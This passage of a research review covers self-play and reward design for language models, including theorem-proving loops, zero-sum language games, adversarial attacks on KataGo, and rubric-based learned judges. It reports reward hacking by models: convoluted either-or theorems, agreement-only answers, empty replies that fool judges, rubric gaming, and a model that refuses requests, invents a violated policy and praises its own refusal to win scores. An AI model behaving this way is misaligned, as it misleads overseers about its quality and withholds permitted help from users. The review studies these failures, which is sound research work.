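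Suppose the solver proves an invented theorem in 2 of 8 attempts, so the first number is 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. The guide gives the theorem three points for being possibly useful, one for being fairly simple, and none for its assumptions, because one is unnecessary. The quality score is therefore four points out of eight, or 0.5, and the reward is 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375. The program rescales the rewards within each batch before using them for training.

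Without the guide, the proposer learned to hack its reward. Over 80% of its theorems ended up with convoluted either-or conclusions, compared with fewer than 10% of the original theorems, and the conclusions grew to nearly ten times the usual length. Such a theorem is true if any one of its alternatives is true. The solver presumably had to find a true alternative by chance, so it succeeded just often enough for the proposer to earn a high reward. The solver got many more problems of suitable difficulty, but they were less useful for proving the original theorems.

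To compare methods, Bailey and colleagues fitted the same kind of S-shaped curve that Khatri and colleagues used for RL. The full method's ceiling was 7% higher than that of the best plain RL method they tried. The guide accounts for only a small part of this gain. It raised the ceiling from 65.5% to 67.1%, and differences below about 1.1% may be noise. Showing the proposer an unsolved theorem mattered more. With neither the theorem nor the guide, the loop did no better than plain RL.

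After 6.3 million attempts, the small prover had solved more of the theorems than DeepSeek's 671-billion-parameter version did with four attempts at each. The comparison is uneven, because the small prover had made about 1,900 attempts per theorem and had trained on its successes. Stronger evidence comes from 1,346 theorems that plain RL never solved in 4 million attempts. The self-play system solved almost 10% of them after 8 million attempts, making steady progress from the beginning. Inventing easier problems can therefore help a model solve some theorems for which RL alone provides no reward.

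Bailey and colleagues also tested a proposer that they did not train, similar to the fixed Gemini model that wrote variants for AlphaProof. It helped, but less than a trained proposer, because the solver soon mastered the kinds of theorem that the fixed proposer wrote. This supports Silver and Sutton's view that a strong agent outgrows data from a fixed procedure.

The solver can also stall the loop. With a training method similar to GRPO, it soon proved each theorem either every time or never. The proposer gets no reward in either case, so it stopped learning. Bailey and colleagues avoided this by training the solver only on correct proofs of theorems it proved in at most half its attempts.

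The method still depends on human judgement. The researchers wrote the guide's instructions after a long trial run in which they read the invented theorems and told the guide to give lower scores to theorems with the flaws they noticed. They did not train the guide, but they expect it would also need to learn for the hardest problems, because the most useful intermediate problems will change as the solver improves.

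### Filtering out bad tasks

Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Survive or Collapse*, argue that developers have focused too much on rewards and too little on which tasks enter the training data. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model to predict the output of Python programs it had written. A filter much like the check in Absolute Zero admitted a program only if it ran successfully and gave the same output twice.

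The researchers then varied the rewards, rewarding the solver either for matching Python's output or for agreeing with its other answers. In the second case, an answer shared by *k* of 16 attempts earned *k*/16, whether or not it was right. They rewarded the proposer more for harder tasks, measuring difficulty against either Python's output or the output the proposer had claimed. They repeated the experiment in a toy language with 15 operations, in which every valid program produces one whole number. Before training, accuracy was about 0.14 in Python and 0.53 in the toy language.

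| Filter | Solver's reward | Proposer's answer key | Python accuracy | Toy-language accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | Correct output | Correct output | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| On | Agreement | Correct output | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| On | Agreement | Its own claim | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Off | Correct output | Correct output | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Off | Correct output | Its own claim | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| Off | Agreement | Correct output | 0.002 | 0.38 |
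| Off | Agreement | Its own claim | 0.007 | 0.18 |

Without the filter, accuracy in Python fell almost to zero with every reward, but for two reasons. One applies to a solver rewarded for agreement, which can earn the maximum by giving the same answer in all 16 attempts, even if that answer is wrong. After about 200 training steps the solver was doing this, so every attempt earned the same reward and training no longer pushed it towards correct answers. With the filter, agreement and correctness stayed close together, presumably because most attempts at a program with one definite output agree on the right answer.

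A solver rewarded for correct outputs failed because many of the proposer's programs had no single correct output. Their results depended on Python's internal randomisation, on how Python displays decimals, or on side effects, so the recorded answers, and the rewards based on them, were partly arbitrary.

The toy language doesn't allow ambiguous programs. Solvers rewarded for correct outputs stayed near their starting accuracy there even without the filter, while those rewarded for agreement still got worse. Pu and colleagues conclude that no reward is enough without a filter, but this applies only where the proposer can write ambiguous tasks, which the rules of Go also exclude.

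When the researchers let the filter admit just 5% of the programs that should have failed, the solver's agreement began to diverge from correctness on the training tasks, although its test accuracy hardly changed. Accuracy on output prediction was still 0.65 when the filter admitted 20% of them, but fell to 0.004 at 40%. An average over several kinds of coding test was still slightly above its starting level at 40%, so a developer who watched only the average would have missed the collapse. By contrast, Pu and colleagues cite a study of RL on fixed problems in which a verifier with up to 15% errors worked almost as well as a perfect one. In a self-play loop, bad tasks also influence what the proposer writes next.

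The filter prevented collapse, but the model still stopped improving after about 440 steps. It learned quickly for about 160 steps, while the proposer supplied new problems, and then more slowly from old ones. Late in training, fewer than 1% of the proposer's tasks qualified for the training data, mainly because few were still at a suitable difficulty for the solver.

### What a closed loop can learn

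A model can learn from problems it wrote itself by making information it already has easier to use. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026), the paper behind Liu and colleagues' talk, acknowledges that this doesn't create new information in Claude Shannon's mathematical sense, because the model is only reprocessing what its parameters already contain. A proposer can, for example, easily multiply two three-digit primes, while a solver that sees only the product has to find a way to factor it. If the solver learns a general method, it has gained a skill, even though every answer followed from arithmetic it already knew.

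Go is an extreme case of this. Its rules fit on a page and determine the value of every position, but it took millions of games to turn them into playing strength. Python's rules can serve the same purpose in Absolute Zero. R-Zero has only the solver's own answers, so nothing outside the model can correct a mistake that those answers share.

Liu and colleagues measure what a learner with limited computing power could gain from a set of data *X*. They look for the model *P* that minimises

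|*P*| + E[log 1/*P*(*X*)]

The first term is the length of the model's description, and the second is the average amount of information needed to specify the data once the model is known. The data's learnable information is the length of the best model's description. A million zeros contain very little of it because a tiny model predicts them perfectly, and so do a million coin flips because no model can predict them. Useful training data lies between these extremes, but exactly where depends on the learner, since a pattern too complex for a small model is effectively noise for that model.

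In small experiments with Absolute Zero's tasks, induction produced much more learnable information than deduction or abduction. The amount rose and fell sharply from round to round instead of growing. Liu and colleagues recommend using each improved solver to update the proposer and verifier, giving the model more capacity as it learns, and having the proposer look for outside material on subjects where the solver fails. They acknowledge that the measure is new and that learnable patterns aren't necessarily useful.

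Wang and colleagues use a cheaper measure, which they also call learnable information gain. After each round, they train a very small language model on that round's questions and answers. They then calculate how much harder it finds the next round's text to predict:

*C*ₜ = (average difficulty of round *t*) − (average difficulty of round *t* − 1)

In the 15-round R-Zero run, *C*ₜ reached zero in round 3, one round before accuracy peaked. Across six self-training methods, the warning came one to four rounds before the peak, so *C*ₜ is a practical signal for when to stop. It is weaker evidence that a round contains anything worth learning, because a batch of gibberish would also be hard to predict. When the researchers added outside problems after the warning, the average mathematics score rose by another 2.1 points.

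### Attempts to extend the loop

Several projects have applied the loop to subjects where a program can still check the work. *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026) covers optimisation problems, such as finding the cheapest delivery schedule, and uses standard optimisation software to check solutions. Its system, OPT-Zero, averaged 81.6% on six benchmarks, about as good as the best methods that learn from expert examples. *MM-Zero* (2026) trains a model on images that the system generates. The model's average score in visual mathematics rose from 50.7% to 54.1% in three rounds, and accuracy was still rising after five. *Agent0* extends the method to agents that use tools over several steps.

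Human examples still help with variety. In *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026) had language models write 1,000 requests each and estimated how many distinct kinds of request each set contained. Without examples, the most varied set scored 12.0. With 175 existing instructions as a starting point, the score reached 29.1, higher than the 20.0 for those instructions alone.

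Yu and colleagues also surveyed the field and found that most self-play research is still in areas where a program can check answers. In creative writing or scientific speculation, no program can measure how often the solver succeeds, so the proposer gets no reliable signal of whether a task is too easy or too hard. *G-Zero* (2026) attempts self-play for open-ended writing, and *J-Zero* (2026) adds a judge to the proposer and solver.

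## Language models trained against opponents

Models that set their own problems generate new material to train on, as AlphaGo Zero did with new positions, but unlike AlphaGo Zero, they have no opponent. Other researchers have trained language models in games where one side wins and the other loses, usually against a copy of the same model. For some of these games, mathematicians have proved that the right kind of self-play leads to a strategy that no opponent can beat on average.

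### What self-play guarantees

In a two-player zero-sum game, one player's reward is *R* and the other's is −*R*. Let *p* and *q* be their strategies, meaning the probabilities with which they choose their moves. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that in any such game with finitely many moves,

max over *p* of (min over *q* of E[*R*]) = min over *q* of (max over *p* of E[*R*])

The left side is the average reward the first player can guarantee, even against an opponent who knows *p* and plays the best reply. The right side is the lowest average the second player can hold the first to. Because the two are equal, each player has a strategy that guarantees this result, and such a pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium. In rock-paper-scissors, each player can guarantee an average of zero by playing each move a third of the time. A player who does this breaks even on average against every opponent,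 including one who always plays rock.

Naive self-play doesn't find this strategy. If each version of a program learns the best reply to the previous one, rock leads to paper, paper to scissors, and scissors back to rock. The fourth version is the same as the first, even though each version beats its predecessor in every game and so looks like progress.

In fictitious play, the program instead chooses the best reply to the whole history of moves. After one rock and three papers, scissors scores an average of 0.5 against a random move from the history, and paper scores 0.25, so the program plays scissors. It still cycles through the three moves, repeating each for longer and longer runs, but the share of each move approaches a third. OpenAI Five's games against older versions and AlphaStar's league served a similar purpose.

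This guarantee holds only for two players with opposed interests. Suppose two drivers each score 1 if they choose the same side of the road and 0 if they don't. A program that practises with its own copy may settle on the left and score perfectly, then crash when it meets drivers who keep to the right. Both conventions are equilibria, but a strategy from one fails with a partner who follows the other. In two-player zero-sum games, by contrast, equilibrium strategies are interchangeable.

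The guarantee also fails with a third player, even if the rewards add up to zero. Suppose three players each choose heads or tails, and anyone who differs from the other two pays each of them 1. If all three choose at random, they break even on average. If two of them secretly agree on the same random choice each round, the third differs half the time and loses an average of 1 per round, whatever strategy the third player uses.

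Much paid work is more like the driving example than like Go. For example, a model that practised teaching on a copy of itself might develop a shorthand that the copy understands but a student doesn't.

### Weaknesses in superhuman Go programs

Go meets the conditions, but the proofs assume an idealised learner. A real program learns from the positions that arise in its own games, and may misjudge positions that neither side tries to reach. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, looked for positions that KataGo, the strongest public Go program, misjudges. They trained an adversary in games against a frozen copy of KataGo, and the adversary's search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

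Their first adversary exploited the mechanical Tromp–Taylor scoring. It left a few hopeless stones in KataGo's territory, and KataGo passed without capturing them, so it lost the territory and the game. The adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search.

After the researchers blocked premature passing, a new adversary found a more serious weakness. It gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounds and captures the ring. KataGo usually rates its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. With 4,096 simulations per move, enough to be far stronger than any human, KataGo lost 97.3% of 1,000 games. With 10 million, which takes over an hour per move on good consumer hardware, it still lost 72% of 50 games. Training the adversary took about 14% as much computing power as training KataGo.

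The adversary loses to amateurs, amateurs lose to KataGo, and KataGo loses to the adversary, so even superhuman Go contains a cycle like the one in rock-paper-scissors. A Go expert on the team learned the attack from the game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without a computer's help. Other players have since used it against several other superhuman programs.

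KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its training games from positions of this kind. The original adversary then almost stopped winning, but after Wang and colleagues trained it further, it won 47% of games against the improved program. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of this defence and two other defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* In the first of these two, an attacker and a defender took turns improving over nine rounds. In the second, the researchers replaced KataGo's type of neural network, which works outwards from neighbouring points, with a transformer, the type used in language models.

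| Defence | Defender's simulations per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Training on attack positions, December 2023 | 512 | 91% |
| Training on attack positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer network | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences did make attacks harder. For instance, the attacker that won 81% of games against the nine-round defender won only 4% when the defender used 4,096 simulations. But every defended program still lost to some version of the ring attack, although people can easily teach a novice to avoid it. Since changing the type of network didn't help, Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, because a program has little incentive to explore when its opponent chooses moves exactly as it does.

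These results are consistent with the claim that self-play can surpass people, since KataGo remains superhuman against anyone who simply tries to play well. But they show that a system's average strength is a poor guide to its worst-case performance. This matters more for a model that negotiates contracts or defends a computer network, because its opponents have a reason to search for its weaknesses.

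### Word games and simple board games

In *Self-playing Adversarial Language Game Enhances LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained language models on a taboo-word game. An attacker knows a secret word and, without using it, tries to make the defender say it unknowingly. The defender wins by announcing the word correctly and loses by guessing wrong. If the players run out of turns, the game is a draw. A program can determine the winner by searching the text for the word. The secret words come from a list of 50,000 common words, which keeps the conversations varied.

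The models were too weak to follow the rules reliably, so the method, called SPAG, first trained them to copy the winning side in games that GPT-4 played against itself. They then played their own copies for three rounds, learning from the winner's moves each time, with some ordinary instruction-following examples mixed in. The average score of Meta's LLaMA-2-7B on eight tests of reasoning and knowledge rose from 49.2 to 52.6. A control model that copied GPT-4's games and then trained on the ordinary examples, without self-play, reached 51.2, so self-play accounts for 1.4 of the 3.4 points. For a larger model, Baichuan-2-13B, it accounts for about 1 point of 2.5.

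Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SPIRAL*, used three games: noughts and crosses, a tiny version of poker with three cards, and a negotiation over resources. One model plays both sides and earns +1, 0 or −1 at the end. Because some roles are easier to win from, the program keeps a running average *b* of the reward for each role in each game, and trains on the difference:

*A* = *R* − *b*

Training subtracts a player's average score from the result of each game. If the first player in noughts and crosses averages 0.4, a win counts as +0.6 and a loss as −1.4. Without this correction, the model gradually stopped reasoning before its moves, and its mathematics score fell from 35% to 12%.

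With the correction, 400 training steps raised the average score of the base model Qwen3-4B on eight tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge from 34.0% to 44.5%, although training included no problems from those subjects. Training the model to copy 25,000 winning games played by a larger model raised the average only to 39.7%. Playing an opponent of equal strength also helped. Against a fixed Gemini model, the learner went from losing every game to winning 62.5%, but its reasoning scores levelled off once it had found strategies that exploited Gemini. Training against an opponent that moved at random made the learner worse.

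### Whether the skill carries over to other work

Liu and colleagues attribute the improvement to habits useful in both games and mathematics, such as dividing a problem into cases. For example, a player holding the lowest card can compare folding, which loses one chip, with calling, which loses two. GPT-4.1 identified case-by-case analysis in 72% of the late-stage game records and 71% of the mathematics solutions. These results are consistent with the habit transferring from games to mathematics, but the trained model may instead have learned to write out its reasoning more carefully.

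Other results support that simpler explanation. Training on three-card poker alone raised the average to 43.4%, though the game is too simple to teach much mathematics. In a dice game that none of the models had practised, the base model beat Gemini in 0.2% of games, while every trained version won at least 97%, whichever game it had trained on. An ordinary instruction-tuned model also won 97.6%, so the base model was probably failing to follow the instructions. Models that already had such training gained much less from SPIRAL. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct improved by 2.0 points, and a model taught to reason from DeepSeek-R1's answers improved by 1.4.

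Feng, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Stratagem*, failed to reproduce this result when they ran SPIRAL's published code on the same base model. The model's score on AMC-23, a mathematics contest, fell from 50% before training to 45% after, whereas Liu and colleagues had reported a rise from 42.4% to 61.6%. The contest set has only 40 problems, so the drop amounts to two problems, and Liu and colleagues had averaged 32 attempts at each. Feng and colleagues were also promoting a rival method, and their run was not a close replication. They report about 30 GPU-hours of training, compared with roughly 200 on faster chips for the original.

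Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran the most informative control in *GameSmith*. They had language models write 26 new zero-sum games, and accepted a game only if a second model, given the same description, independently wrote a program that produced the same results. They then trained Qwen3-4B to copy a larger model, using the same number of tokens from different sources, and tested it on 13 sets of reasoning problems.

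| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None beyond the base model | 45.5 |
| Copying the larger model's solutions to non-game problems | 60.8 |
| Copying its play in SPIRAL's three games | 60.6 |
| Copying its play in the larger collection of games | 62.5 |
| The same, followed by self-play | 64.9 |

Ordinary reasoning examples from the same larger model would have provided 15.3 points of the total 19.4-point gain. The wider range of games added 1.7 points, and self-play added 2.4. So competing against an opponent seems to improve reasoning outside the games, but by much less than SPIRAL's headline result suggests.

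An opponent may not be necessary. *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) describes a model that practised only on logic puzzles after pretraining. The share of hard olympiad problems it could solve at least once in 32 attempts rose from 16% to 36%. But the reward needs to depend on success. In a similar experiment with proof-like tasks, *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) found that random rewards lowered the average score on other tests by 1.3 points.

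All these tests of transfer consist mainly of questions with definite answers. They provide some evidence that practice at games helps with mathematics, but almost none that it would help a model manage a project or treat a patient.

### Opponents in games without a clear winner

For most requests people make of a chatbot, no rule says who has won. SPIN, which Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, avoids the problem by using a collection of good answers. The current model learns to tell these answers from ones written by its previous version, and then becomes the opponent in the next round. In the ideal case, each round changes the probability of answer *y* to question *x* as follows:

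*p*ₜ₊₁(*y*|*x*) ∝ *p*ₜ(*y*|*x*) · (*p*_data(*y*|*x*) / *p*ₜ(*y*|*x*))^(1/λ)

Here *p*_data is the probability of the answer in the collection, and a larger λ means smaller steps. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and the collection gives the better one 80% of the time while the model gives it 20% of the time. With λ = 2, the model's probability of giving the better answer rises to 50%, then 67%, then 74%, and approaches 80%. At 80%, the model's answers are indistinguishable from the collection's, and training stops.

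SPIN therefore gives the model an opponent but no reward for writing better answers than those in the data. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed set of human answers "inherently imposes a ceiling" on the model. In their experiments, OpenAI's models had written the answers, so the model was learning to match another AI system. Its average score on six tests rose from 58.1 to 63.2, with each round adding less than the one before. A developer could still get better answers than the data's average by running the model at a low temperature, as with the chess imitators, but more rounds of SPIN wouldn't help.

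Language Self-Play, a method from Meta, needs no collection of answers. In *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training*, Kuba, Gu and colleagues (2025) had one model act as both proposer (which they call the challenger) and solver for everyday requests. A reward model scores the answers. The solver is trained to raise the score and the challenger to lower it, which makes this a zero-sum game, unlike Absolute Zero or R-Zero.

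The challenger can win by making impossible requests. After 1,000 rounds, it was asking for a working submarine that could dive to 100 metres using only a 12-litre scuba tank. The solver found shortcuts too, and with one reward model it learned to answer most requests in Python code, whether or not code was useful. To prevent this, the researchers had the original model rate each exchange for clarity and helpfulness, and added the rating to both players' rewards. This gave the players a shared interest, so the game was no longer zero-sum.

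GPT-4o, acting as judge, preferred the answers of the model trained by self-play to those of the original Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct in 40.6% of comparisons. The original model wins about a third of comparisons with itself, because many are ties. Ordinary RL on existing requests reached 40.9%, and adding self-play afterwards raised this to 43.1%. Self-play without existing requests therefore did about as well as ordinary RL with them, and gave a small further gain when added after it. Self-play still needed a reward model, and Kuba and colleagues acknowledge that, without verifiable rewards, the quality of that model's judgement limits how good the solver can become.

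## Learned judges and rubrics in place of a winner

In Meta's Language Self-Play, a reward model scored the two players. No program can check whether a letter of condolence is tactful or a treatment plan is sensible, so for much of what people ask of a chatbot, the reward has to come from a learned judge, a language model trained or instructed to score answers.

### Where the score comes from

In RLHF, the reward model's scores, *r*, predict that people will prefer answer A to answer B with probability

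1 / (1 + e^(−(*r*_A − *r*_B)))

This is the Elo formula in different units. If A's score is one point higher, people should prefer it about 73% of the time.

Collecting enough comparisons is expensive, so many developers instead instruct an existing language model to score each answer, for example from 1 to 10. They can change the standard by rewriting the instructions. But these judges have biases. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) lists several, including a preference for longer answers and for the judge's own writing.

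A rubric makes the standard explicit by dividing it into criteria. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used a separate rubric for each question. In one version of their method, a judge decides whether the answer meets each criterion *j* (*c*ⱼ = 1) or not (*c*ⱼ = 0), and the reward is

*r* = Σ *w*ⱼ*c*ⱼ / Σ *w*ⱼ

where *w*ⱼ is the criterion's weight. In an invented example, a user writes that one side of their father's face has drooped and his speech is slurred.

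| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the user to call an ambulance at once | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Asks when the symptoms began | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Explains what a stroke is | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Lists risk factors | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Describes the likely hospital tests | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Describes recovery | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **Reward** | | **0.6** | **0.6** |

Answer A is two sentences long and might save the father's life. Answer B is a thorough essay that never mentions an ambulance. Both earn the same reward. If the judge also wrongly counts B's advice to "seek medical attention" as telling the reader to call an ambulance, B earns 1.0 and training favours it. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on imperfect verifiers, separates errors in the specification, such as the tie, from errors by the judge, such as misreading B's advice. A better judge fixes only the second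 kind of error.

Rubrics have an advantage over a yes-or-no reward when every attempt fails. GRPO learns nothing if all the attempts get the same score, but a rubric usually gives eight imperfect essays different scores, so the model can still learn from them.

### What rubrics have achieved

Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on about 20,000 medical questions and, separately, about 20,000 science questions. OpenAI's models wrote the rubrics from reference answers, and GPT-4o-mini was the judge. The best version showed the judge the whole rubric and asked for a single mark. Compared with training on marks given without a rubric, it achieved relative gains of up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians, and up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test.

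A smaller experiment used 3,500 HealthBench conversations for training and 1,000 others for testing.

| Training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Copying expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge's mark alone | 23.9% |
| Judge's mark, with a reference answer to compare | 31.7% |
| Rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Rubric that people wrote | 34.8% |

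A rubric or a reference answer raised the score by about 8 points, and a rubric based on a reference answer raised it by 12. However, GPT-4o-mini also graded the HealthBench answers, so a model that had learned to exploit GPT-4o-mini's errors would have scored well. The science result is more reliable because a multiple-choice test has definite answers, but the gain was much smaller.

Training with a learned judge can also include mathematics. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) reports that training on a mix of mathematics problems and ordinary requests, with one reward model scoring both, kept the gains in mathematics and added most of the gains in conversation.

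Moonshot, a Chinese company, used rubrics to train Kimi K2, which it released in 2025. The model compared its own answers against written criteria, and Moonshot kept improving the model's grading with results from tasks that have verifiable answers. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) points out that methods like Moonshot's often bring human experts back in to design rubrics and select data. Kimi K2's training also included RLVR, so we can't tell from the model's overall quality how much the rubrics contributed.

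*A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes training a model for Indian languages against a judge that received only the final answers. When the developers also rewarded the shortest reasoning, the reasoning's average length fell from 6,020 characters to zero while the judge's scores rose. They left the judge-trained version out of the released model.

### Rewarding the probability of a reference answer

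If a reference answer exists, a developer can do without a judge. The model reasons about a question, and the developer then calculates the probability that the model would give the reference answer. The reward is higher when the reasoning makes that answer more probable.

*Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (2025) introduced VeriFree, which rewards a model's reasoning by the probability that the model would then write the reference answer. If that probability is 30%, the reward is 0.3. A program that rewarded only exact matches would give the same reward on average over many attempts. The two methods are equivalent when a question has only one correct answer, worded in one way.

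That condition often fails outside mathematics. The probability of an answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so one unexpected word can make it very low. If three tokens have probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, their product is 0.072. *RLPR* (2025) uses the average instead, which is 0.6, and reports scores more than 7 points higher than VeriFree's on two reasoning tests.

*Checking the Checkers* cites a comparison with human labels on general questions, in which RLPR's reward had an AUC of about 0.90, against 0.69 for a model-based checker and 0.61 for a rule-based one. An AUC of 0.90 means that a randomly chosen correct response scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one about 90% of the time. But rewards like RLPR's still give too little credit to correct answers that are worded differently.

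This method has no judge for the model to exploit, but it rewards the model for matching an answer somebody already has. It can teach a model to reach known answers through better reasoning. Open questions have no reference answer, and an essay better than the reference would probably be scored as worse.

### Why quality peaks and then falls

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured what happens when a model trains against a reward model for too long. Human ratings would have been too expensive, so the OpenAI researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters to define true quality. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models on most of them. They then trained a language model against one of the small reward models and tracked the score the large one gave its answers.

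The small model's score kept rising, while the large model's score rose, peaked and fell. It followed the curve

*R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β log *d*)

where *d* is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, so it measures how far training has moved the policy. Quality peaks when log *d* = α/β − 1. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.4, the peak is at *d* = 4.5, and by *d* = 12 the model is no better than when it started. Larger reward models had a similar α but a smaller β, which moves the peak later and makes it higher.

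Penalizing a model for moving away from its starting point didn't improve the best quality it reached at a given distance from that point, so the penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) has since derived a law linking the damage to the amount of preference data. The law closely fitted experiments in which a 70-billion-parameter model defined true quality.

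Random errors in the scores wouldn't normally cause a fall. If the score is true quality plus independent noise, and both vary equally and follow a bell curve, then answers that score two points above average are one point better on average. Half of the apparent improvement is illusory, but quality still rises. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore adds a third term to the judge's score:

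score = true quality + bias + noise

A biased judge wrongly favours some feature of an answer, such as its length. A model can learn to produce that feature every time, but it can't learn to exploit random errors.

A small invented example shows the same rise and fall. A model answers a question correctly 30% of the time, and a judge accepts 80% of correct answers but only 40% of ordinary wrong ones. One answer in a hundred is wrong but especially convincing, and the judge accepts 95% of these. In each round, the developer trains the model to reproduce exactly the mixture of answers the judge accepted.

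| Round | Correct answers | Convincing wrong answers | Judge's acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 1% | 53% |
| 7 | 89% | 10% | 81% |
| 20 | 49% | 51% | 88% |
| 40 | 3% | 97% | 95% |

The judge makes many mistakes but still raises the model's accuracy from 30% to 89%, because it accepts correct answers twice as often as ordinary wrong ones. Over a longer run, the outcome depends on whether the model can find any kind of wrong answer that the judge accepts more often than correct ones, and hardly at all on the judge's average accuracy. For the same reason, wrongly accepting a bad answer usually does more damage than wrongly rejecting a good one, as *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* reports. Consistently rejecting good answers mainly delays learning.

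### How models exploit their judges

The crudest exploits contain no answer. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that a model in training started replying with only a phrase such as "Solution" or "Thought process:". The judge, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, accepted these replies even though it had been given the correct answer. In later tests, two large open models accepted "Thought process:" in roughly 60–90% of cases, and GPT-4o accepted punctuation alone in up to 35%.

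Zhao and colleagues largely fixed this by adding 20,000 empty opening sentences, labelled as wrong, to a judge's 160,000 training examples. The new judge almost never accepted the tested phrases and still agreed with people at a high rate. But a developer can fix an exploit this way only after noticing it, and an empty answer is much easier to notice than a subtly bad one.

Models trained with rubrics learn to write answers that seem to meet more criteria than they do. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model on medical and science questions and compared its judge's decisions with those of three leading models. Every 25 training steps, they calculated the share of criteria newly credited by the judge that all three leading models rejected.

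With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, that share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. The judge might give full credit to an answer that met only half of a two-part criterion, or that implied a claim without stating it. With the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science. The stronger judge made the same kinds of error in similar proportions, but far less often. The model trained with it was still improving on HealthBench at the end of training, while the model trained with the weaker judge had lost a quarter of its gain.

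However, a better judge didn't fix the rubrics. Strong judges preferred the trained model's answers when they used the rubric, but preferred the answers from before training when they didn't. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. Mahmoud and colleagues work at Scale AI. *Rubrics as Rewards* also came from Scale AI and used the same training judge, GPT-4o-mini.

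*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) traces part of the problem to adding up points, as in the stroke example. In one trained model's answer, the advice to call 911 first appeared after 2,165 characters. Training made answers cover more of the rubric, but they became less appropriate than the untrained model's answers when judged by separate criteria from physicians. Grouping the rubric's criteria so that an answer had to satisfy related ones together reversed a third of this decline.

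Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, found the same rise and fall as in the 2022 curves. In medicine, the score a stronger judge gave an 8-billion-parameter model peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. In science, the stronger judge's score fell by more than 21 points, to about 46%. A constant difference in strictness between the two judges can't explain why one score fell while the other rose.

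The researchers then left out a random 30–50% of the criteria at each step, so that no single trick earned a reward every time. This raised the final science score from about 46% to 53%, but both versions still ended far below their peaks.

Evaluation by a stronger judge can fail too. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained small judges to imitate GPT-OSS-120B. Models trained against judges that gave a score immediately soon began to score worse with GPT-OSS-120B. Models trained against judges that reasoned first scored very well with it, but when the researchers read the answers, they found that the high scores were misleading.

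One of these models, based on the small Llama-3.1-8B, learned to refuse the request, invent a policy that the request supposedly violated, and add an assessment praising its refusal. This also worked on GPT-4.1, the judge for a public test of creative writing. The model beat Gemini 2.0 Flash in about 90% of comparisons and ranked above much stronger models, although its responses were largely useless. A high score from a learned judge is therefore weak evidence that a model has become better at writing, even if the judge is stronger and wasn't used in training.

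### When judging is easier than producing

Defenders of learned judges reply that judging an answer is often easier than writing it, so a model could surpass its judge, just as it can surpass human raters. How much easier depends on what the judge has to examine. A single false step can invalidate a mathematical argument, and someone who couldn't have found the argument may still spot that step. Checking a summary against a short document is also easier than writing a good summary. But when the answer is only a number, the judge has no reasoning to check, so it has to solve the problem itself or guess from how plausible the number looks.

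Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on its own judgements of its answers to school mathematics problems. The answer format suppressed the model's reasoning, which left little to inspect when judging. The share of answers the model accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while its accuracy stayed at about 20%. Its wrong answers also became more convincing to other judges. A panel of models from three families still accepted 55% of them, even though acceptance required all the models to agree.

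The gap between a judge's acceptance rate and the model's accuracy can't exceed the share of wrong answers, so it was smaller when the model could reason and was usually right. Judges can therefore overstate accuracy most on problems that a model usually gets wrong, which include most problems beyond human ability.

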